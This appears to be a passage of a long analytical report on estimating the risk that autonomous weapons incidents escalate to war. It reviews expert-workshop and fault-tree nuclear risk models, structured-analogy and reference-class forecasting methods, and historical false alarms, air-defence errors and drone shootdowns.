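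The three workshops' results were most consistent on which steps matter most. The researchers calculated how much a 1 percent cut in each conditional probability would reduce the risk of an attack on a US state. The largest reductions came from three steps: from American nuclear use to an attack on a US state, from the adversary's regional use to American use, and from a nuclear alert to regional use. This ranking can be stable even when estimates of the total risk vary, because the reduction from cutting a step's probability depends on the share of the total risk that comes from paths including that step. Two people can therefore agree on the ranking even if one thinks war is a million times more likely than the other does.

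The ranking is partly a result of how the researchers defined it. Many participants expected escalation to go up the ladder one threshold at a time, which puts the steps near the top on most routes to an attack on a US state. The ranking is also of limited practical use, because participants who were told which step was most important by their own numbers often struggled to suggest a way to make it less likely. An early nuclear alert was a more promising target. If an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, participants' estimates implied a 40 to 45 percent chance that it would do so before the 100 deaths.

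The Carnegie Endowment researchers regret giving each workshop a different adversary, because they couldn't tell whether differences in the results came from the countries or from the people in the room. They also say that making the shortcuts optional may have biased participants toward crossing one threshold at a time. They didn't ask how uncertain people were about each probability, because they thought this would make a hard task unmanageable. Some participants had never encountered conditional probabilities before, and a few still struggled with them after practising.

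Other choices were also debatable. The estimates covered the length of the crisis rather than a fixed period, and they counted a nuclear test outside the adversary's own territory as nuclear use. Keeping the numbers private prevented anchoring but also stopped participants from challenging one another's figures. The researchers suggest trying small teams or collecting estimates during a wargame. They also advise forecasters to give at most one significant figure and to publish the uncertainty prominently.

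Defenders of these forecasts argue that the spread reflects real disagreement about escalation, and that abandoning forecasts would only hide it. This is a persuasive reason to collect the estimates, but it doesn't justify a government relying on the median when the estimates are so far apart.

Someone studying autonomous weapons could avoid part of the problem by estimating the probability of an outcome fewer steps away. The Carnegie threshold of 100 more deaths is close to the one in the question about 2027 to 2031, and a forecaster needs only one conditional probability to get from a fatal incident to that threshold. Estimating the chance of nuclear war would require several more steps, each with its own error.

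### A model built for autonomous weapons

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, appears to have the only public model that puts a number on each step from an incident involving an autonomous weapon to escalation. The page contains leftover machine-written text and an unsourced table of expert survey results, so its inputs are not evidence about the risk. The model is still a useful example because it contains a mistake that any reader can find with a calculator.

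The model correctly multiplies four factors to get a 19.5 percent chance of escalation per incident. The page also gives an annual risk of 4.2 percent. But with 25 independent incidents a year, the chance of at least one escalation would be 1 − (1 − 0.195)²⁵, or 99.6 percent. To get 4.2 percent from 25 incidents, the risk per incident would have to be about 0.17 percent, less than a hundredth of the page's figure. The two published figures would agree if there were only about one incident every five years.

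A reader of any such model should first check whether each number is per incident, per year or per crisis, and then how the model converts between these units. If the conversion depends on a further factor, such as the chance that an incident happens during a crisis, the model should include that factor explicitly, with a reason for its size.

The word "incident" needs a definition too. A 19.5 percent risk might be conceivable if an incident means a lethal attack on a rival's warship, but not if it includes every drone that briefly tracks the wrong vehicle. A model can overestimate the risk of escalation if it uses the broad definition to count incidents and the narrow one to set the chance that each escalates.

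Readers should check whether each factor has a source and whether its estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A factor with no source is a guess, and multiplying it by three others and reporting the answer to a tenth of a percent doesn't make it more reliable. Varying each factor within its plausible range shows how much the answer depends on it. If all four estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of 81, although a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

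Finally, a reader can compare the result with the record. If the risk per incident were 19.5 percent, the chance of 14 incidents in a row without escalation would be less than 1 in 20. At 0.17 percent, it would take about 1,750 incidents for such a run to be that unlikely. A short list of incidents that met the model's definition and did not escalate could therefore refute the higher figure, but hardly any list would be long enough to refute the lower one.

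### A nuclear model with some data

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a more careful model to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles in the mistaken belief that the other had attacked.

Some researchers have used a fault tree, a method that engineers apply to nuclear power plants. The analyst starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it, multiplying probabilities where several events must all happen and adding rates where any one event is enough. The tree can therefore include more than one route to war, unlike a single chain of events.

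The main route follows the American warning procedure. If one sensor system picks up a possible missile, officers hold a conference to investigate. If a second kind of sensor appears to confirm it, they hold a more serious conference. If they then have high confidence in the warning, they bring in the president, who must decide whether to launch before the missiles would arrive. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian procedure works roughly the same way.

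Barrett and colleagues' appendix helps to separate the inputs that rest on data from those that are guesses.

| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage false alarms | 43 to 255 a year | US figures, 1977–1983 |
| Second-stage false alarms | 0 or 2 a year | US figures, 1977–1983 |
| Start of a US–Russia crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
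| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Leaders launch after a top-level false alarm in calm times | 33% on average, with low values likelier | One case, with no launch |
| Leaders launch after a top-level false alarm in a crisis | 50% on average, with all values equally likely | No cases |

The one case is from 1995, when Russian leaders considered an immediate nuclear response to what turned out to be a Norwegian scientific rocket. The averages in the last two rows match those from Laplace's rule for one trial and for no trials. Almost nobody believes that a president would launch in response to half of all false alarms in a crisis. The 50 percent represents a lack of information, and the final probability depends directly on it.

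Barrett and colleagues gave each input a range of values. A computer drew one value at random from each range, calculated the annual risk, and repeated this 10,000 times. The mean was 2 percent a year and the median 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 percent, a 350-fold range. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

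That range is far narrower than the one from the Carnegie workshops, but this doesn't make the model more accurate. One team chose all the ranges, and the computer drew most inputs independently, so extreme values often cancelled out. If the same conditions make false alarms more frequent and leaders more nervous, the true range is wider.

The model does account for one important kind of dependence by using separate branches for crises and calm periods. Under its inputs, the two countries spend an average of about 14 hours a year in crisis, yet crises produce about half of the estimated risk. This is partly because, in the model, it takes less evidence for a warning to count as serious during a crisis. An average over the whole year would have hidden how much of the risk comes from those few hours.

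Barrett and colleagues compared the result with the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no such war occurred. That record gives a 95 percent upper bound of 8 percent a year, well above their mean. They concede that this is a weak test. The chance of going 37 years without such a war is 47 percent if the annual risk is 2 percent, and 93 percent if it is 0.2 percent.

They also give reasons why the result may be too high or too low. The wide ranges for unknown inputs probably push it up, while leaving out failures that nobody thought of pushes it down. The false-alarm data were already three decades old, because the US military had stopped releasing them. The model uses the Lugar survey to estimate how often terrorists might cause a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues think the survey's figures are probably too high, partly because its design seems likely to have anchored the answers. This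 has little effect on the total because terrorism is a separate branch that adds only a small amount, but the same error in a step on the main route would have changed the result in proportion.

When Barrett and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms assumed in the model, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion. With fewer past alarms that officers had handled safely, the model gave each new alarm a higher chance of reaching the president. When forecasters use near misses as data, a higher count likewise implies more opportunities for escalation but a lower chance that each one escalates.

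Comparisons between policies may be more useful than the totals. If both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If only one country did so, it would fall to 0.5 percent. These comparisons depend less on the launch guesses, because changing those guesses affects the risk both before and after the move. But they still depend on the tree correctly describing how false alarms lead to war.

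A fault tree for autonomous weapons would probably have the same mixture of inputs. Navies could count close encounters between uncrewed vessels, and trials could measure how often the software misidentifies a target, but nobody has a record of how governments respond to a peacetime attack that no person ordered. A forecaster who followed Barrett and colleagues would put the chance of armed retaliation at 50 percent on average, while one who borrowed a rate from incidents with crewed ships and aircraft might choose 5 percent. That choice alone would change the final estimate tenfold, even with good data on encounters and errors.

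## How is a historical analogy turned into a forecast?

To estimate an escalation rate from past incidents, a forecaster first has to choose which incidents to include. Most people who compare autonomous weapons with something older never make this choice explicitly, because they aren't trying to produce a number.

People who draw historical analogies often only want to suggest how something could happen. The flash crash of 2010 is enough on its own to show that automated systems reacting to one another can get out of control faster than people can step in. Others use an analogy to argue for a policy. A campaigner may compare autonomous weapons with landmines, which many states have agreed to ban. That comparison can be a good argument for a treaty even though it doesn't help estimate how likely a war is.

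To get a probability from history, a forecaster has to specify which past cases count, how much weight each one gets and what happened in each. The forecaster also has to apply the same rule to cases that ended quietly as to cases that ended in disaster.

### How leaders pick their cases

Without a rule for choosing cases, people tend to pick vivid ones or ones that support what they already want to do. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied the American decision to intervene in Vietnam, using declassified documents and interviews with senior officials. Khong concluded that three analogies could account for Washington's choices: the Korean War, the Munich agreement of 1938 and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Officials used these analogies to reason about their choices as well as to justify them, but policymakers often use analogies poorly.

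Vietnam itself later became a vivid case, which the Obama administration often cited, as Hornstein describes in *Afghanistanization* (2021). Green and Armstrong's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004) uses the war as an example of availability, with people expecting wars to end badly because they easily recall the American withdrawal.

A set of analogies can also mislead when every case in it ended the same way. According to Richard Neustadt and Ernest May's *Thinking in Time* (1986), President Truman had three cases in mind when he decided to send troops to South Korea in June 1950: Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931–32, Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. In all three, other powers did little and the aggressors went on to further conquests. Anyone who used this list to estimate how often unopposed aggression leads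 to more would get 100 percent. Carefully rating each case's similarity to Korea wouldn't change the estimate, because the list has no case that ended differently. Neustadt and May supported the initial decision but, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, faulted Truman's tendency to draw false analogies.

History & Policy (2016) describes cases in which American policymakers seem to have used history to justify a decision they had already made. A milder version of this is to stop searching at the first convenient case. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after comparing it only with the Welsh port of Milford Haven. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later, the tanker Sea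 Empress ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

War on the Rocks explains that Neustadt and May's remedy was for staff to first list what they knew, what was unclear and what they were presuming. When someone offered an analogy, they would list how it resembled the present and how it differed. Making these lists slows people down and may expose a bad comparison, but it doesn't produce a probability.

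### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, designed a procedure that produces a forecast. The organiser writes a short, accurate description of the situation, with advice from experts who are unbiased or whose biases oppose one another. The organiser usually adds a list of possible outcomes, then recruits at least five people who are likely to know of similar situations.

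Each expert first describes as many analogies as possible, without considering how similar they are to the present situation. The expert then writes down how each analogy resembles that situation and how it differs, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list. The organiser derives a forecast from these answers by a rule fixed in advance. Green and Armstrong's rule was to take the outcome of the analogy the expert had rated most similar.

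In one completed questionnaire about a hostile takeover in the telephone business, the expert recalled a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The expert matched the highest-rated analogy, the bank takeover, to the outcome "succeeds at about the price offered", so that became the forecast. The bidder actually bought only the mobile phone business, the outcome the expert had matched to the lowest-rated analogy.

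The organiser applies the rule because Green and Armstrong think experts are useful sources of information but unreliable at combining it. Their data weakly support this. In 22 cases, experts made a personal forecast that contradicted their own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent when the rule was applied to the same experts' analogies.

### The test on eight conflicts

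Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, each with three to six possible outcomes. They disguised the conflicts whose results they thought experts might know. Some experts followed the procedure, and others used unaided judgement. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compared game theorists with role-players on the same eight conflicts. The role-players were students who acted out each dispute as the people involved, and their decision served as the forecast. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

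| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 18 | 57 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 31 | 36 | 43 | 60 |
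| Two states' dispute over water | 33 | 50 | 92 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 57 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 | 31 | 62 |

Unaided experts were only slightly more accurate than guessing or than students, who were right 29 percent of the time. Experts with at least five years' experience of managing conflicts did worse than those with less. Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided judgement on seven of the eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, an advantage this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100.

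Eight conflicts is a small sample, and two of them, the football players' pay and the water dispute, account for about three-quarters of the improvement. On the other six, structured analogies averaged 36 percent and unaided judgement 31 percent. The experts were also volunteers, about 1 percent of the people Green and Armstrong emailed. They were not randomly assigned to methods, so those willing to fill in the longer questionnaire may have been more careful.

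In Green and Armstrong's study, experts who thought of two or more analogies, and who had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for everyone else who used the method. This is the study's most impressive result but also its least reliable, because the 60 percent comes from 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict. Even if the forecasts were all independent, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points in either direction. Green and Armstrong also tried other ways of identifying good forecasters, and on two of these, years of experience and self-rated experience of similar conflicts, the forecasters who scored higher were less accurate. When researchers compare several subgroups, the best result is often partly due to luck.

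Knowing several cases well would plausibly help a forecaster. For autonomous weapons, suitable experts might include a naval officer who has been through a mistaken shooting and has studied others. Nobody has direct experience of a war that such a weapon started.

Role-play did better still, beating the game theorists on every conflict. Its most common result was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and practitioners had expected game theorists to be right about 50 percent of the time and role-players 40 percent. Green found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so the comparison tests their judgement more than it tests game theory.

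The water dispute is the only one of the eight in which states might have gone to war. In 1975, Syria had dammed the Euphrates and Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam. Experts using structured analogies correctly predicted in 11 of 12 forecasts that Syria would release more water. That is encouraging, but all 12 forecasts are about a single event, which ended peacefully. A method that always predicted peace would have been right every time, so the result can't show whether structured analogies would identify the rarer dispute that ends in war.

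### What a multiple-choice score can and can't test

Green reports that for six of the eight conflicts, the list of possible outcomes was written after the conflict had ended. Whoever wrote it could make sure it included something close to what happened, whereas a real forecaster may leave out the eventual outcome. Five people who knew how the conflicts had ended rated the options, and in three conflicts most of them thought that no option fully matched the real decision.

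Experts might also have recognised a disguised case. Green and Armstrong asked about this and threw out the responses in eight instances where an expert had correctly identified the conflict. A half-remembered case is harder to catch. In the pay dispute, American football players demanded 55 percent of their sport's revenue and then went on strike for most of a season. Experts using structured analogies had to search their memory for similar disputes, which could have reminded them of the real one. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would have favoured structured analogies, which beat unaided judgement by 39 points on this conflict.

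For escalation, the scoring is a bigger limitation than either of these. Green and Armstrong measured how often a method picked the right outcome, but not whether its probabilities were well calibrated. Someone asked to pick the most likely outcome of a peacetime drone incident would nearly always say "no escalation" and would usually be right, whether the true risk was 1 percent or 20 percent. The experiments therefore give some reason to organise analogies carefully, but they don't show that the share of analogies with a given outcome is a good estimate of that outcome's probability.

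Green and Armstrong also tried two rules that use every analogy instead of only the most similar one. One picked the outcome with the highest total similarity rating, and the other divided the analogies among outcomes in proportion to those ratings. Both were right about 40 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the original rule. A forecaster who calculates a probability by weighting cases by similarity therefore uses a rule that did slightly worse than the original in the only one of these tests that included a dispute between states.

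### Later tests

Two later studies used a simplified version in which the experts drew the final forecast from the analogies without a fixed rule. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts about two government programmes in a European Union country, one subsidising students' laptops and the other teaching parents about internet safety. Analogies reduced the average error by 8.4 percent compared with unaided judgement, though they made forecasts worse on two of the five questions. The experts came up with only about one analogy each. The Delphi method reduced the error by 27 percent. A group of five who shared their analogies over dinner reduced it by 54.4 percent, but there was only one such group.

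In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised account of a real space mission and asked what share of its objectives it would achieve. Guessing among the five options would be right 20 percent of the time. Unaided students were right 22.6 percent of the time (12 of 53) and students using analogies 27.3 percent (12 of 44), so the apparent improvement came entirely from fewer people answering the second time. Discussion groups scored 57.1 percent, but their members had already worked on the same question twice and had internet-connected laptops, so some may have identified the mission.

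In both studies, groups that pooled their analogies did best, whereas Green and Armstrong found no benefit from collaboration. The group meetings lasted about three hours, while Green and Armstrong's collaborators typically spent 45 minutes, which may explain the difference. Neither study tested the full method or was about a conflict, so they add little to what the original eight cases show about predicting what governments will do.

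### Reference class forecasting

Unlike structured analogies, which begin with cases that experts remember, reference class forecasting begins with a category of cases. The forecaster takes the base rate from all the cases in the category, or from a fair sample, before adjusting for what is unusual about the present case. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* compares this to medicine, where a pale patient may look alarming, but a good diagnosis starts with how often similar patients suffer the feared event.

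Green and Armstrong retell a well-known example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was working with a small team on a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months to prepare a proposal. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to think of comparable projects. This expert said that about 40 percent of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought the present team was below average. The project took eight years. The expert had known this record when he made his first guess but hadn't used it.

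Asking people to think in frequencies doesn't seem to be enough to improve their forecasts. In another experiment, Green and Armstrong asked some students to imagine 100 situations like the one described and say how many would end in each way, while others chose the most likely outcome. Both groups were right 33 percent of the time. The students had no real cases to count, so this result doesn't refute reference class forecasting. It suggests that the method's benefit comes from the record of past cases rather than the wording of the question.

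For the question about attacks between 2027 and 2031, a reference class might be every peacetime incident since 1990 in which one state's forces killed members of another's without orders from their government. The forecaster would have to look for all such incidents, including those that made no headlines, and count how many led to at least 100 more deaths within 30 days. Each incident would count once. An expert using structured analogies can include a stock market crash if it seems similar enough, but a reference class of armed incidents excludes it.

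Reference classes are harder to bias through memory than structured analogies, but forecasters can still disagree about which cases belong in the class. Adding remote border clashes between infantry patrols makes the class larger but a worse fit for an autonomous weapon. Counting only incidents with uncrewed systems improves the fit but leaves only a handful of cases. Structured analogies avoid that choice by giving less weight to less similar cases, but they rely on experts' recall and ratings.

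### Three cases, one of them a market crash

Suppose an expert wants to estimate the probability that a peacetime attack by an autonomous weapon will escalate. The expert recalls a false alarm and a drone shootdown, neither of which escalated, and a market crash in which automated trades did cascade. The expert rates their similarity to the attack as 4, 7 and 5 out of 10, respectively. The weighted estimate is the market crash's rating divided by the sum of the ratings, 5/(4 + 7 + 5) = 5/16, or about 31 percent.

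| Choice of cases and weights | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The three cases as rated | 31% |
| All three cases count equally | 33% |
| Market crash rated 8 instead of 5 | 42% |
| Market crash rated 2 instead of 5 | 15% |
| A second drone shootdown without escalation, rated 7 | 22% |
| Only the most similar case counts | No escalation |
| Market crash removed | 0% |

The estimate depends more on which cases are listed than on how they are rated. Raising the crash's rating from 2 to 8 moves the estimate from 15 to 42 percent, but removing the crash takes it to zero, because no other case ended badly. Two experts can therefore follow the procedure honestly and get very different estimates, since one who fears autonomous weapons will readily think of the crash, while one who favours them will readily think of more drones that governments lost without going to war.

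There is good reason to remove the crash, because the procedure requires the expert to match each analogy's outcome to an outcome of the situation being forecast, and a cascade of trades doesn't match a war. No government had to decide whether to fight over the crash. At most, it is evidence about an earlier step, in which machines keep reacting to one another before anyone can stop them. It could help to estimate the probability of that step in a decomposition, but not to predict what ministers would do afterwards.

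Without the crash, the estimate is zero, which is no more believable than 31 percent because two cases without escalation can't rule out even a high risk. One way to address this is to combine the analogies with a base rate. Suppose the forecaster uses the invented base rate from earlier, 5 percent with the weight of 20 incidents, and counts each analogy as a fraction of an incident according to its similarity rating, so the crash counts as half an incident. The estimate is then 1.5/21.6, or 6.9 percent, with the crash and 1/21.1, or 4.7 percent, without it. The base rate and its weight now largely determine the estimate, but the forecaster can check the base rate by counting incidents, which can't be done for a similarity rating.

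## Which earlier weapons and accidents are used as analogies, and do they fit?

The false alarm, the drone shootdown and the market crash in that example have real counterparts that writers on autonomous weapons often cite. Each is evidence about a particular step on the way to war: a machine makes a mistake, machines react to one another, or a government decides how to respond. A case that fits one step well can be useless as evidence about another.

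### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile and, a few minutes later, several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the command centre for the warning satellites, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In the popular version of the story, Soviet procedure called for a nuclear counterstrike and Petrov alone prevented it.

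Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, draws a narrower lesson from Petrov's case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and might not work, and he thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with five missiles. Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. The interviewer objects that today's language models might reason much as Petrov did. Scharre accepts that they might, but questions how reliably they would do so, since nobody has data from a real surprise attack to train them on.

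Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the most Petrov could have set off was far short of a war. His centre ran only the satellites. Above it were the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, which would contact the political leaders. The computer apparently sent the first alarm up this whole chain automatically, so Petrov couldn't have withheld it and could only add his assessment.

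If everyone above Petrov had believed the alarm, the leaders could have issued what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and there would have been no explosions. Podvig thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, partly because alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly and officers knew the system was unreliable. The think tank Chatham House gives Petrov more credit for calming the situation, but it too names the preliminary command as the step his report may have prevented.

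Podvig's account also has weaknesses. It relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no Soviet documents on accidents have come to light. And a preliminary command would not have been harmless, because it would also have allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

Only the machine's error in the Soviet false alarm carries over to autonomous weapons. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting, and a drone's target-recognition software can fail in much the same way. But the Soviet alarm had to pass through several command posts and a policy of waiting before it could lead to the use of any weapon, whereas a drone that mistakes a patrol boat for an attacker can sink it.

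A less famous Soviet malfunction may be a better analogy. In the mid-1970s, according to Podvig, a technical fault sent about thirty missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. One centre obeyed, and staff at the others recognised the mistake. If autonomous systems running the same software had received the order, they would probably all have gone on alert.

### A count of American false alarms

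American false alarms are documented in totals as well as individual accounts, because two senators investigated two false alarms that occurred in June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that between January 1979 and June 1980 officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors. They held another 147 about readings that might have been a threat to North America. Four times they went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. They had never held a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

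The four threat assessments resulted from a falling rocket body, simulated data fed into the warning computer by mistake, a Soviet training launch and a faulty computer chip. The chip inserted the digit 2 at random into messages that normally showed zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off over the Pacific. Within minutes, the command posts concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers fitted no plausible attack and different posts were seeing different numbers. Hart and Goldwater reject any suggestion that the United States came close to launching. Another false warning from those years went further up the hierarchy. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the national security adviser was about to telephone President Carter when the warning turned out to be false.

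These figures come from nuclear warning, so using them to estimate a rate for autonomous weapons requires specifying when the weapon would fire. A machine that attacked in response to every possible threat would have attacked 147 times in eighteen months, while one that waited for the evidence behind a threat assessment would have attacked four times. A stricter rule might have reduced that to zero, but it would also miss some real attacks.

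Estimates based on a false alarm also depend on how close it came to disaster. In the nuclear model by Barrett and colleagues, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 is the only case in which leaders faced a top-level alarm and chose not to launch. Podvig doubts that leaders faced such an alarm. President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear command terminal that day, but no disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to him a day later. Without this case, the model's average probability that leaders launch after such an alarm in calm times rises from 33 to 50 percent. The total risk need not rise, because the estimated frequency of such alarms would also fall.

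### Dead Hand

In 1984, American intelligence watched the Soviet Union fire two long-range missiles forty minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, described this as a test of a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the Soviet leadership. The General Staff would first activate a radio station near Moscow. If the station then lost contact with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would send a launch order to special rockets, which would fly over the missile fields and transmit the order directly to the missiles. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic.

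If Blair is right, Dead Hand is the clearest precedent for a state letting a machine decide whether to escalate. It would also support Horowitz and colleagues' argument that automation appeals most to countries that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike.

Other accounts give people a larger role. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the system passes authority to one man in a bunker with a launch button. Podvig describes the system, officially named Perimeter, as a means of communication. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have announced to the enemy when they switched it on. Documents show that the idea had too little support and that the system never worked that way. On this point Podvig's account is stronger than Blair's, which relied on interviews, but Podvig concedes that outsiders don't know how much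 freedom the reserve post's operators had.

In that case the analogy supports a different conclusion, since Soviet leaders considered full automation under extreme pressure and rejected it. Any version of Dead Hand is a poor model of an accident, because it needs a human to activate it and nuclear explosions to trigger it. It could make a nuclear war much worse but could hardly start one by misidentifying a boat.

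It also doesn't provide a rate of accidental launches, because the system was switched off for most or all of the decades in which none occurred. Blair said the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but clearly higher in a crisis. Baum (2020) summarises a RAND paper that advises the United States to try to make Russia less likely to activate the system.

### Errors by automated air defences

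On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that fighter aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken an airliner climbing along a commercial route for a fighter descending towards the ship.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that can engage targets automatically in one of its modes, but it was not in that mode when the ship shot down the airliner. The captain decided to fire, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members under stress reported a descent, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The case is at least as good an argument against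 relying on frightened people as it is against automation, though critics of automation often cite it.

Iran did not openly retaliate. It took its complaint to the United Nations and later to the International Court of Justice. Two weeks after the shootdown, it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think Iranian leaders saw the attack as a sign that the United States was about to join the war against them. If so, the mistake may have helped bring about the ceasefire.

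Automation contributed more to the errors of Patriot, an American air defence system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery misidentified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. A Pentagon advisory panel later said that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews were trained to trust the software.

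Between those two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, and destroyed the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. This case most resembles the opening of a flash war of all those here, because a machine's signal led one unit to shoot at another. The incident ended after one shot, and nobody was hurt. Unlike rival fleets, both units were under a common high command that could tell them to stop.

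The Patriot's friendly-fire rate in the 2003 Iraq war depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. That rate is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a Patriot's decision to fire. A pilot planning a flight needs the rate per sortie, which was roughly one in 20,000, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down two of them.

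These are the best historical cases for the first step, in which a machine picks the wrong target within seconds. They provide no evidence about retaliation, because the people killed served the United States and its closest ally.

Later air defence errors did involve two states. Ukraine hit a Russian airliner during an exercise in 2001, Syria hit a Russian military aircraft in 2018, Iran hit a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 and Russia hit an Azerbaijani one in 2024. None of the countries that lost aircraft attacked the state responsible in response. But the two states were allies or at peace in each of these cases, and Iran was much weaker than the United States when the US shot down its airliner in 1988. None of these cases shows what happens when an error kills soldiers of a hostile state of similar strength. A closer analogy is India's accidental launch of a cruise missile that landed in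 Pakistan in March 2022. Pakistan only protested, but the missile carried no warhead and killed nobody.

### The Global Hawk and other lost drones

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then cancelled them. He said that killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said that an American plane with about 35 people on board had been nearby and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. Both sides therefore explained their restraint partly by whether an aircraft had people on board.

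People who think drones make crises safer cite the Global Hawk case, and experiments on how people respond to drone losses support their view. But governments have also shown restraint when crews died. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing 31 people, and President Nixon considered strikes but ordered none. We therefore can't tell from the Global Hawk case alone how much difference the absence of a crew made.

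Two shootdowns by Turkey in 2015 offer a closer comparison. In October, Turkey shot down an apparently Russian-made drone that had crossed from Syria, with little consequence. In November, it shot down a crewed Russian bomber, and the pilot died. Russia imposed economic sanctions and moved advanced air defences into Syria, but did not attack Turkey. The difference fits the idea that losing a crewed aircraft provokes a stronger response, but Russia also denied that the drone was its own, which made the loss easier to ignore.

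A larger problem is that the Global Hawk was the target of the attack. Its loss is good evidence about how states respond when two navies' uncrewed boats sink each other, but weak evidence about how they respond when an autonomous weapon kills sailors. In December 2019, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed, and within a week of those strikes it killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. This response was far harsher than the response to the lost drone, although other things had changed since the drone was shot down in June, including an attack by protesters on the US embassy in Baghdad.

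Iran then fired missiles at bases housing American troops. A few hours later, an Iranian air defence crew expecting an American counterattack shot down the Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. So the crisis made a mistaken attack more likely while also making both governments readier to use force.

### Drones across borders in 2025 and 2026

Russia's war against Ukraine has produced many border incidents. In September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland in one night, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Vigil Consilium's *Is the pattern of entries into allied sovereign airspace changing in kind* (2026), from a small analysis site, lists sixteen confirmed entries by uncrewed aircraft into six NATO states over the following year.

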